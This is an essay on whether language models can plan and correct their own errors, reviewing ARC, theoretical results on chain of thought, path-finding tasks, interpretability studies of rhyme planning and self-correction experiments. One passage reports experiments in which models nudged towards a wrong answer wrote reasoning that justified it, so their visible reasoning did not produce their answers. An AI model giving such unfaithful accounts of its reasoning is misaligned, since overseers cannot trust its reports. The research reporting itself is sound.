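Word2Vec, a system developed by researchers at Google, represented each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and gave similar vectors to words that often appear together. In 2013 the researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gave the vector for "queen". The same adjustment worked for other male nouns, so it was in effect a small program for finding the female equivalent, although nobody had trained the system to do this.

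In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, an October 2023 essay, Chollet described language models as a vastly larger version of the same thing. On his account, a model stores millions of "vector programs", and a prompt retrieves one and supplies its inputs. In the prompt "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite" and "in the style of" point to the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs.

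The programs form a continuous space, so a prompt can land between two that the model learned and produce something intermediate. A model can therefore produce outputs that were not in its training data, although some will be wrong. A small change in wording also leads to a slightly different program, which is why people have to experiment with prompts. Chollet argued that this would be unnecessary if the model understood the request, since "rewrite" and "rephrase" mean the same thing. Sensitivity to wording is weak evidence that a model does not understand, because small changes in wording also affect how people answer survey questions.

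Chollet presented the picture as "only a mental model", one of several worth having. It resembles Kambhampati's approximate retrieval, except that the language model stores procedures as well as text. It can apply a procedure to inputs it has never seen, so a new poem or a solution to a new school math problem is not evidence against his view. The language model should fail when neither a stored procedure nor a blend of nearby ones fits the task.

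He explained this consequence in June 2024 on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*. His example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said, without giving figures, that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but not nine. A system that could work out the method would handle all of these shifts equally well.

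As a counterexample, Patel cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after being given a grammar book and a dictionary for it. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Patel complained that when models deal with novelty, "you just call it interpolation". Chollet answered that if interpolation could handle every kind of novelty, language models would already have reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for him means learning as efficiently as people do. Like Kambhampati's argument that training only turns planning into retrieval, Chollet's explanation could be used to explain away any success unless there is an independent way to tell which tasks are new.

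Chollet agreed that language models generalize to some degree rather than merely recite, because they have limited capacity and must build new programs from pieces of old ones. He also agreed that people rely heavily on memory. But he called the models' generalization "intrinsically limited" because a trained model is a curve fitted to data and is reliable only near that data. This claim about architecture applies to deep learning in general, not only to systems that write one token at a time.

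### What he meant by autonomy

Chollet published *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy* on 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out. By automation he meant software that does human tasks using rules people wrote or examples they supplied. He thought nearly all AI of the time was automation, though it could also assist people's thinking if developers built it into the right tools. Autonomy would require an artificial mind that sets its own goals and adapts to situations its creators did not foresee. Such a mind might even have emotions or consciousness. He called it science fiction "today and for the foreseeable future".

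Chollet compared AI to an animated cartoon. A character can seem alive in every scene somebody has drawn, and drawing more scenes makes it more convincing, but it cannot respond to a scene nobody planned. His practical example was self-driving cars, on which companies had spent about $100 billion over ten years, roughly half the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo program. Driverless cars were only beginning to handle a controlled subset of driving situations. He attributed that progress to years of engineering and millions of lines of human-written code, not to simply adding data and enlarging the model.

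In the essay, Chollet claims that the AI of 2022 could not adapt to situations its designers had not planned for. He also predicts that extending those systems far into the future will still produce only automation, just as better clocks do not lead to a time machine. He gave no date or test for the prediction.

Neither claim rules out long unsupervised work. Chollet counted driverless taxis as automation, for example. A language model that works alone for a day on an assigned job refutes him only if the job includes situations that nobody prepared it for. Whether a system has goals of its own is harder to test, and his definition of intelligence does not require such goals, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out.

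He conceded to Patel that memorization could automate almost any work that does not change, but said that programmers deal with novelty all the time. He said an employer who unknowingly hired a language model as a programmer would notice "probably on the first day". He also predicted that the number of software engineers would grow over the next five years.

### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

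The puzzles in the 2019 paper make up the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle has a few pairs of small grids of colored squares. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

Here is an invented puzzle of this kind. Every input is a black grid with two red shapes on it.

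1. The first example has a bar of three squares and a single square. In the output, the bar is blue and the single square is still red.
2. The second has a block of four squares and a pair. The block turns blue.
3. The third has a cross of five squares and a bar of three. The cross turns blue and the bar stays red.

After the first example, the rule might be to paint every shape of three or more squares blue. The third example rules that out, because its bar of three stays red. Painting the larger shape blue fits all three examples. The new grid has a pair and a single square, so the correct output has a blue pair. A solver that copied what happened to the most similar shape would leave the pair red, because the pair in the second example stayed red.

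The puzzles need only what Chollet calls core knowledge, such as counting, symmetry and the idea of an object, which children have by about age four. Language models have this knowledge too, so he argued that they failed because they could not combine it in new ways. He told Patel that average people scored about 85%. Patel pointed out that the people tested were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and might not be typical.

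Patel also suggested that the format was to blame, since a language model receives the grid as a string of digits, which a person would also struggle with. Chollet replied that the grids are small and use only ten symbols, and that language models did fine on slight variations of puzzles they had trained on, so they could evidently read the grids.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that a good score on ARC might still show only skill at this type of puzzle. A single correct answer may not even show that the solver has learned the rule in a form it can reuse. *PotARCin* (2026), a newer test, examines this by applying the same rules to closely related cases.

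### The scores before o3

GPT-3 scored zero on the public puzzles in 2020. GPT-4 scored close to zero, and GPT-4o got 5% in 2024. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary that this progress took four years. The table gives scores that ARC Prize published for 2024. Models may have trained on the public puzzles, which are on the internet, while the semi-private ones are not.

| System | Semi-private puzzles | Public puzzles |
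|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21% |
| Ryan Greenblatt's system | 43% | 42% |

Chollet's summary follows OpenAI's models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also an ordinary language model, scored nearly three times as high as GPT-4o, though still far below the human level. Progress without reasoning models was therefore faster than he suggested.

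He contrasted these scores with those of program search, which involves no language model. A programmer supplies 100 or so basic operations, such as finding shapes or changing a color, and the computer tries combinations until one turns every example input into the right output. Two or three examples can be enough, because the computer can check each candidate program against them exactly. The weakness is the number of candidates, since 100 operations can form a million chains of three and ten billion chains of five.

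According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, this brute-force approach had reached up to 50% years earlier. That figure probably overstates its performance. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that the record on the private puzzles was only 33% before the 2024 contest, so the 50% must come from other puzzles or from several programs combined. But Chollet told Patel that program search was still close to the record in June 2024, which put it far ahead of GPT-4o.

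The best results with language models came from adding program search or further training on each puzzle. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had GPT-4o write many candidate programs for each puzzle and checked them against the examples. Jack Cole got about 35% with a model roughly a thousandth the size of the largest ones. He trained it on millions of generated puzzles, then trained it a little more on the examples in each test puzzle before it answered. Without that last step, Chollet said, such a model gets 1% or 2%. Chollet considered the step a form of program synthesis, which he thought ordinary models couldn't do because their weights stay fixed after training.

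Chollet himself recommended a hybrid in which deep learning guides a program search. Greenblatt's system is close to that, so its 43% supports Chollet's recommendation as much as it supports language models. Some readers credited Greenblatt rather than GPT-4o, but others replied that a weaker model in the same system would do much worse.

### Would a high score have counted?

Patel asked whether a score of 80% on ARC within a year would mean that language models were on track to AGI. Chollet doubted that it would happen, and said that if it did, "you would also have to look at how this was achieved". Some readers called this inconsistent, arguing that if low ARC scores are evidence that a model can't handle new problems, high scores should count equally as evidence that it can.

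Chollet answered that a model can pass for the wrong reason. Developers could write puzzles by hand, generate hundreds of millions of variations and train a model on them, and some of the variations would overlap with the test. He also admitted that ARC was imperfect, since some of its puzzles resembled each other and others might resemble material online. A test can reasonably be more informative when a system fails than when it passes, provided its author says in advance what would count as a genuine pass.

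In the same interview, Chollet ruled out training that tries to anticipate the test, but allowed code interpreters and a modest amount of training on core knowledge. Asked again about an 80% score, he said it would "quite possibly" mean that language models were on track, and that he would like to see it from a model that had not been trained to anticipate the test. He said he would change his mind if he saw a "critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts to something truly new.

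This became a practical question in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 passed 75%. Whether Chollet's conditions are met depends on a model's training data, which AI companies seldom disclose in full. To get around this, he had suggested in the interview that anyone testing a commercial model write new puzzles that are obvious to people and as original as possible, and keep them private.

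## The opposing case: writing one token at a time does not rule out planning

LeCun, Kambhampati and Chollet each inferred a limit on language models from the way developers build and train them. One reply is that the order in which a program delivers its output is weak evidence of how it chose that output. People speak one word at a time, yet they often know how a sentence will end before they begin it. Finding out whether a language model can do anything similar takes both mathematics and an examination of the model's internal workings.

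### What prediction demands

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents the simplest defense of these models before criticizing it. By the chain rule of probability, a good enough next-token predictor can reproduce any source of text exactly. Suppose a writer tosses a coin to choose between two occupations, and only then writes "She is an accountant" or "She is a lawyer". A model can produce the two sentences equally often by giving "an" and "a" a probability of one half each after "She is", then adding the noun that fits. The model can get the probability of "an" right only by taking account of the nouns that might follow, so its next-token probabilities have to reflect the writer's planning.

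Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, took this further in an April 2023 essay, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, arguing that predicting what people write can be harder than writing it. Anyone can list large numbers with their two prime factors by choosing the primes and multiplying them. A model that reads the product first must factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. Similarly, a model has to predict experimental results that scientists only had to report. Training can therefore reward more skill than the people who wrote the text had. If some of those people were carrying out plans, a model that worked out the plans would predict their words better.

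This argument is about what training rewards, which may differ from what it produces. Yudkowsky did not expect a GPT model to factor large numbers. A model that lacks a skill predicts the text that requires it badly, and training improves whatever is easier to improve. Kambhampati could accept the whole argument and reply that approximate retrieval predicts most text well enough. The argument shows that predicting only the next word does not rule out planning, but it gives no reason to think that any particular model plans.

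### What a model can compute by writing more

The critics' second premise was that a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this limits a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Earlier proofs had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only a narrow class of problems, even with the best possible weights. If some widely believed conjectures about computation are true, such a transformer cannot always track which of five cups hides a ball through a long series of swaps, or tell whether a map of one-way streets contains a route from one point to another. Kambhampati's example of a model that must answer a logic problem with a single yes or no is therefore sound.

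Merrill and Sabharwal found that the effect of letting the model write intermediate tokens first depends on how many it writes compared with n, the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | A narrow class of problems, without the cups or the one-way streets |
| About log n | Little more, and still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can, including the cups |
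| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly what an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which moves along a tape reading and writing symbols. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. For the next step, the transformer needs the symbol at the machine's current position. It adds up the moves recorded in its earlier tokens to find that position, then finds the latest token that records a symbol written there, so the text serves as the machine's memory. LeCun had objected that a model's earlier tokens stay in its input and lead it astray, but keeping them there also lets the model store intermediate results.

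Blocksworld is easily within this limit. A planner can always put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up, and PlanBench accepts plans that are longer than necessary. So computational limits do not explain a transformer's failures at Blocksworld when it can write out its working.

The result is still far from showing that real models plan. With Merrill and Sabharwal's method, finding a route through one-way streets takes about n² tokens for a map of n tokens, so a 1,000-token map might need about a million. They call such long computations "likely intractable in practice". Their transformer is also idealized, with slightly unusual internal components and numerical precision that grows with the length of the text. The precision may not matter much, since the related-work survey in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a later proof by Li and colleagues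 that a chain of thought also lets transformers with finite precision solve problems that otherwise need many more layers.

The larger gap is between what a transformer can compute and what it learns to compute in training. Merrill and Sabharwal chose their transformer's parts themselves, and they point out that this does not show that training would find them. They suggest studying whether reinforcement learning might help models use the extra power.

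### A simple task that next-token training does not teach

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task to show that ordinary training can miss a solution the model can represent. The task uses a network of numbered points in which several separate arms lead out from a starting point. The prompt lists the links in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write the path between them. Suppose the two arms are 7→12→30→4 and 7→45→9→16, and the goal is 16. The answer, 7, 45, 9, 16, is easy to find by working backwards, because only 9 leads to 16, only 45 leads to 9, and 7 leads to 45.

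In ordinary training, a model predicts each token of the answer given the correct earlier tokens. When it is learning to predict the 9, it already has the 45, so it only has to find the link that begins with 45 and copy the other end. This shortcut works at every step except the first, where 7 leads to both 12 and 45. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that Kambhampati also used as a warning.

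Once the model has learned the shortcut, only predicting the first step can still train it to work back from the goal. But getting that step right takes the whole backward chain, and a chain with one wrong link doesn't improve the prediction. With ten candidate operations for each of five links, there are 100,000 combinations to search and no signal when one is nearly right. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) argues that this is at least as hard as learning to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones, where changing any digit reverses the answer.

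Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer from scratch, an already trained GPT-2 model, and Mamba, a model that is not a transformer. They trained each on up to 200,000 examples, until it got all of them right. On new networks of the same shape, the models did about as well as choosing an arm at random, which is right about 50% of the time with two arms and 20% with five. When the researchers forced some models to start down a random arm, the models almost always followed it to the end, whether or not it led to the goal.

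The failure on the path task is a different problem from LeCun's accumulating errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that his formula assumes a model has learned to predict each token accurately and slips only occasionally while writing. Software that catches the slips and backtracks might recover a good plan. In the path task, the model has no plan to recover. A verifier, as in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, could still make the model guess until it hit the right arm, but the model would contribute only guesses.

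The simplest remedy was to have the model write the path backwards, from goal to start. Even models trained from scratch then learned the task. The researchers tried replacing the correct earlier tokens with a meaningless placeholder, so that the model had to work out the whole path from the prompt. This worked for some of the easier networks, but in most cases the model could not even learn its training examples.

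Later work has found the same failure and further remedies. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), researchers trained a model to predict the order of upcoming tokens as well as the next token. It solved every test problem on a network with five arms of length five, where next-token training alone failed. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) disputes how general the failure is, reporting that models can learn the task with ordinary training in some other settings.

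The path task is weak evidence that the autoregressive architecture prevents planning. The model that writes the path backwards is also autoregressive and also learned by predicting the next token. A model could write the path backwards in its chain of thought, then copy it forwards as the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge that the first step requires such a chain of thought, which their training data leaves out.

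The task does support a narrower claim about learning from finished work. People publish the proof, story or itinerary and usually throw away the drafts in which they worked backwards from the ending. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on novels would therefore invent conflicts at random and force contrived resolutions on them, although they say this is hard to test.

### Looking inside a model that is writing a poem

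*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2023), by Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4, argued that the model could be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI, but agreed that it planned its text badly. When asked for a short poem whose last line had the words of the first line in reverse order, with both lines making sense, GPT-4 wrote an ordinary first line that was nonsense when reversed. The paper attributed failures of this kind to a process that only moves forward and cannot revise what it has written. On arithmetic, GPT-4 did much better when told to write out the intermediate steps.

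A failed poem shows that a model did not plan well enough, but a model could write a successful one without planning, by improvising until the end of each line and then picking a word that rhymes. To find out whether a model plans its rhymes, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024 by Anthropic, their employer. Individual neurons in such a model respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a stand-in that is easier to interpret. It has 30 million "features", many of which are active for one recognizable concept. They used it to trace which features led to which output, then tested their conclusions on the original model by turning features up or down.

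They asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected to find improvisation. Instead, they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They tested this in several ways:

- When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model was much more likely to end on another rhyme, and the rest of the line changed to suit it. One version was "His hunger was a powerful habit".
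- When they suppressed both words and turned up a feature for "green", the model became more likely to end on "green", which does not rhyme. The change worked only at the line break and had no effect at any other token.
- When they traced the word "like" in the original line, they found that the "rabbit" feature had contributed to it. The model was preparing a comparison that would end in a rabbit.
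- When they injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line on the injected word 70% of the time. After a first line about gray clouds and falling rain, the "green" version was "And all the world is wet and green."

This is good evidence that an autoregressive model can choose a word several words ahead and write towards it, which is enough to refute the claim that writing one token at a time makes planning impossible. It is less clear how often models do this. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because the model does not always plan. They say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and that they chose to present its successes.

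### What happened in other models

Because Claude is a closed model, outsiders cannot repeat the experiment. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tried a simpler version on 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged each model's internal activity at the end of lines that rhymed on one sound, subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at a single token. This usually changed the rhyme about as reliably as the model rhymed without the intervention. It could also change the words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma 2 wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when pushed towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

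Maar and colleagues concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models. But they changed each model's internal state wherever the change worked best, and *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that for most of the models this was at the last word of the first line. Changing the internal state at the word the model has to rhyme with is a lot like editing the first line of the poem. A model that improvised would also end on the new rhyme, so the change of rhyme alone is poor evidence of planning. The changes to the words before the rhyme are better evidence.

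Ma and Rui tested the line break separately by running a model on two poems with different rhymes and copying its internal state at the line break from one run into the other. In the largest Gemma 3 model, which has 27 billion weights, this switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time, though they used only five pairs of poems. It had almost no effect in every other model they tested, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights. A simple classifier could often read the coming rhyme from the larger models' internal states at the line break, but those other models relied on the rhyming word in the first line instead.

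When Ma and Rui used the classifiers to predict the word eight tokens ahead in ordinary prose, the predictions were no better than guesses based on how common each word is.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) proposed a stricter definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. Under the new definition, an internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write both that word and earlier words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen applied this to five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that continues with "an" must already be predicting "accountant".

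The smallest models always wrote "a". The largest, with 14 billion weights, correctly wrote "an" more than 80% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Turning these features off made the model worse at choosing "an". Turning them up fivefold in cases where a model had failed made it much better. Turning up random features did not help.

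The models did less well on the couplets. The larger ones usually began the second line with little preparation, then detected near the end that a rhyme was due and used the first line to find the sound it needed. When the researchers changed the rhyme features, the largest model ended on the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of 60%. But the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-weight model, though they found some signs of it in short phrases such as "in the night".

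These studies support a modest version of the defenders' case. A mid-sized model can look one word ahead. At least one commercial model plans lines of verse, and one open model probably does too. Larger models plan ahead more, which is evidence against the view that scale adds only knowledge. But models can rhyme well without planning the line, so success at a task that seems to need planning does not show that a model planned.

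### From a rhyme to a day's work

Planning a rhyme means looking only one line ahead, whereas a programming job may take hundreds of actions. A system that finishes such a job might choose its later steps internally before it writes anything about them. It might instead do all its planning in the text, by writing down a goal, checking what it has done and deciding on the next step. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof shows that planning entirely in the text is possible in principle, with no internal look-ahead beyond the next token.

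Reading the chain of thought will not show which of these happens. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers nudged models towards a wrong answer, and the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. In those cases the answer came first, and the visible reasoning did not produce it.

A better test would apply the couplet experiment to an agent in the middle of a long task. Researchers would look for an internal state that represents a later step, such as a database change needed twenty actions later, before the text mentions that step. They would then alter the state without changing the text. If the agent planned internally, the actions in between should change to prepare for the new step, while equally large random alterations should not have this effect. Researchers would also rewrite the plan in the agent's notes and see whether its actions followed the new version.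 The effects of the notes and the internal states are hard to separate, because the model computes its internal states from the text, so editing the notes also changes the states.

If altering the model's internal states changed what it did while its notes stayed the same, internal planning would explain at least part of the success. If only the notes mattered, the defenders would still be right that an autoregressive system can plan, but the planning would happen in the notes. That result would also fit Kambhampati's objection to models that answer immediately.

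The tools for this are not ready. Hanna and Ameisen say that few large open models have the readable stand-ins their method needs. A long task also has no single final word, like "rabbit", to trace back from, although they think researchers could start from a broader action, such as a refusal.

Reasoning models might differ from the models in the path task because of how they are trained. In ordinary training, a model continues from the correct text even when it has just predicted a wrong word. In reinforcement learning, it continues from the words it chose, including bad ones, which may train it more strongly to plan. One could test this by running the same interventions on a model before and after reinforcement learning, using tasks longer than a couplet.

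## Do errors accumulate, and can models correct themselves?

Even a model that plans ahead will sometimes write a wrong step. LeCun's formula, P(correct) = (1 − e)^n, assumes that errors are independent and permanent. The second assumption matters more, because if a model can correct itself even at a modest rate, its accuracy does not have to fall towards zero as its answers get longer.

### If errors can be undone

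Suppose a model solves a problem in steps. If its work so far is on track, it makes an error at the next step with probability e. If its work is off track, it finds and repairs the error at the next step with probability r. LeCun's formula is the special case in which r is zero.

Let p be the probability that the model is on track at a given step. It can be on track at the next step either because it was on track and made no error, or because it was off track and recovered:

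p[next] = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)r

Over many steps, p settles at the value where errors and recoveries balance, so that pe = (1 − p)r. Solving for p gives

p = r/(e + r)

This result does not depend on the number of steps. If the chance of an error at each step is e = 0.01 and the chance of recovering at each step after an error is r = 0.2, the model works for 100 steps on average before it makes an error, then takes an average of five steps to recover. It is therefore on track for 100 of every 105 steps, or about 95% of the time. With the same e and no recovery, it would complete 1,000 steps without an error about once in 23,000 attempts.

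| Chance of recovery at each step (r), with e = 0.01 | Long-run share of steps on track |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.001 | 9% |
| 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 83% |
| 0.2 | 95% |

In the long run, only the ratio of r to e matters, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors but is also a tenth as likely to repair them does no better.

LeCun's formula gives the chance that every step is right, while r/(e + r) gives the chance that the model is on track at one particular step, such as the last. The second formula suits a math question, since the final answer can be right even if the model made and fixed mistakes on the way. LeCun's suits a task like copying a 10,000-digit number, where every digit must be right and the model cannot go back and change one.

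The theoretical paper *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) assumes that adding more text never brings an output closer to the correct one. That assumption makes sense for the copied number but not for a chain of thought, where a model can retract a mistake. In *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues credit the writer Gwern with pointing out in 2023 that a model's chance of being wrong can therefore go down as well as up.

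Examples of recovery are easy to find. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, had a small Llama 3 model continue a text that began "Mark Zuckerberg is the CEO of Apple". The model wrote "Wait, no that's not true" and correctly named Facebook. On other attempts it left a false company uncorrected. The example shows that a model can recover, but it is little evidence of how often models do, so the dispute is about the size of r.

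### The evidence from 2023

LeCun cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested models on three tasks that can be made longer without changing the method: multiplying numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two adjacent ones. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. On all three tasks, accuracy fell from nearly perfect on the smallest problems to almost zero on the largest.

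The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every intermediate step. Some models suddenly learn a general method if training continues long after their scores stop improving, so the researchers spent $50,000 on training GPT-3 far past that point, but it did not learn one.

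Dziri and colleagues suggested two causes: the models matched patterns from their training, and early errors spoiled later steps. They concluded that these models have a fundamental difficulty working through a problem in sequence, and that step-by-step instructions cannot remove it.

Their results are better evidence of pattern matching than of accumulating errors. If errors simply accumulated, accuracy should decline smoothly as problems got longer, but GPT-3's accuracy dropped sharply on problems outside its training range. It probably never learned a general method for multiplying, so e was much higher on unfamiliar problems. The worked examples also came from an algorithm that makes no mistakes, so GPT-3 never trained on solutions in which a mistake was corrected. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how large r could be with other training.

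Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested whether models can correct their own mistakes. They had a model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again, with no outside information about whether it was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
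|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school math | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-3.5, school math | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| Llama 2, school math | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered a sample of 200 questions from each test, so a difference of a point or two means little. But no model in the study did better after two reviews than at first, even with other wordings of the review.

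Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of the researchers had checked each answer against the known solution and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. With this help, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on the math problems, and GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. The known solutions kept the models from abandoning a right answer, which amounts to setting e to zero. Without them, GPT-3.5 changed right answers to math problems into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

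*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) disputes this, reporting that models can correct themselves if the prompt is neutral and the software always picks the most probable token. The paper covers four models and six datasets and gives no error bars. Huang and colleagues had met both conditions in one test of GPT-4 Turbo, using a prompt that said the answer could be correct or incorrect. The model's math score still fell from 91.5% to 88%, then rose to 90%.

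### A poor judge of its own work

Kambhampati's group published two experiments in October 2023 that show what was going wrong. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati, 2023) tested GPT-4 on graph coloring, which means coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points have the same color. GPT-4 solved 16 of 100 problems in one attempt. When a second copy of GPT-4 checked each answer and gave feedback for up to 15 rounds, the pair solved only one.

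GPT-4 wrote a correct coloring at some stage on 40 of the 100 problems. The GPT-4 instance checking the answers rejected 39 of these colorings, reporting clashes that did not exist. The other counted as a success only because it came after the last check. In a separate test, GPT-4 approved only two of 100 correct colorings.

When a reliable program did the checking, GPT-4 solved about 40% of the problems. Telling it which points clashed helped no more than saying the answer was wrong. GPT-4 did equally well when it wrote 15 separate answers with no feedback and the program picked out any that were correct. In this experiment, GPT-4 benefited from having more guesses rather than from the criticism.

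The second experiment used Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem the group also used to test planning. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, found that GPT-4 solved 40 of 100 problems in one attempt, 55 when it checked its own plans, and 88 when the VAL validator checked them. Self-checking helped here, though perhaps only by allowing more attempts. The main problem was that GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 faulty final plans.

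GPT-4 thus rejected nearly every correct coloring and accepted nearly every faulty plan. Its verdict depended far more on the type of problem than on whether the answer was right. The two tests also gave different results on feedback. With just a yes or no from VAL, GPT-4 solved 37 of 50 Blocksworld problems, and with details of the first error it solved 43. Valmeekam and colleagues considered this difference minor, but with only 50 problems it could reflect chance or a real benefit. They left chain-of-thought prompting for later work, so their results do not show how well GPT-4 could check a plan if it worked through the steps first.

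### What training changed

In 2024 Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves. Reasoning models then learned, through rewards for correct final answers, to check and reconsider their work, as DeepSeek reported of R1. Researchers can test how well models correct themselves by putting a mistake into a model's reasoning and letting the model continue.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, tested whether seven open models would correct errors inserted into their reasoning. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, such as a misplaced decimal point or a division in place of a multiplication, and the first model continued as though the altered text were its own. In one problem, a worker earned 1.2 times her usual rate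 for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 calculated an overtime rate of $15 an hour, then corrected it to $12 using the 1.2 given in the problem.

The researchers also ran a version in which the altered opening came from a different model. These are some of the results on school math problems, as percentages of correct answers:

| Model | No error inserted | Error in its own opening | Error in another model's opening |
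|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning model) | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 |

R1 lost only seven points when the error was in its own opening. Llama 3.3, which is not a reasoning model, recovered almost half the time, so Silver and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability large models already have. QwQ did well only when the opening was in its own style, which suggests that its training tied self-correction to that style.

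The scores also allow a rough estimate of r. If about ten steps of each solution remained after the error, r would be about 0.01 for Command R7B, 0.06 for Llama 3.3 and 0.2 for R1. R1 writes much longer solutions than the other two, so its r is probably below 0.2, but it also has more steps in which to recover.

Silver and colleagues acknowledge that the inserted errors may have been artificially easy to spot. A model's own mistakes are probably harder for it to find, because whatever caused them can also keep it from noticing them. They also tested recovery from only one error in each short solution, so the experiment can't show whether R1 would keep recovering over thousands of steps.

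### Correcting other people's errors

Models are better at correcting errors that appear to be someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong statement either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The model corrected a user who claimed that 1 + 1 is 3, but when its own reply already gave 3 as the answer, it ended the reply without correcting it.

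Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models. On average, they reached the right answer about a third as often when an error was in their own reply as when the same error was in the user's message. He called this difference the "self-correction blind spot" and measured it at 64.5%, where 100% would mean a model never corrected itself. Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model from Anthropic, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

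The cause seems to be mainly the training data. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however". The typical example had none in the ordinary datasets that developers use to teach models to answer questions, but 30 and 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, with no extra training, reduced the blind spot by an average of 89.3% across the models.

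These models could therefore recognize many of the errors but did not revisit them without a cue. But Tsui added "Wait" only after wrong answers, so his test measured r but not e. The same cue might also make a model abandon right answers, as GPT-3.5 often did when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its work.

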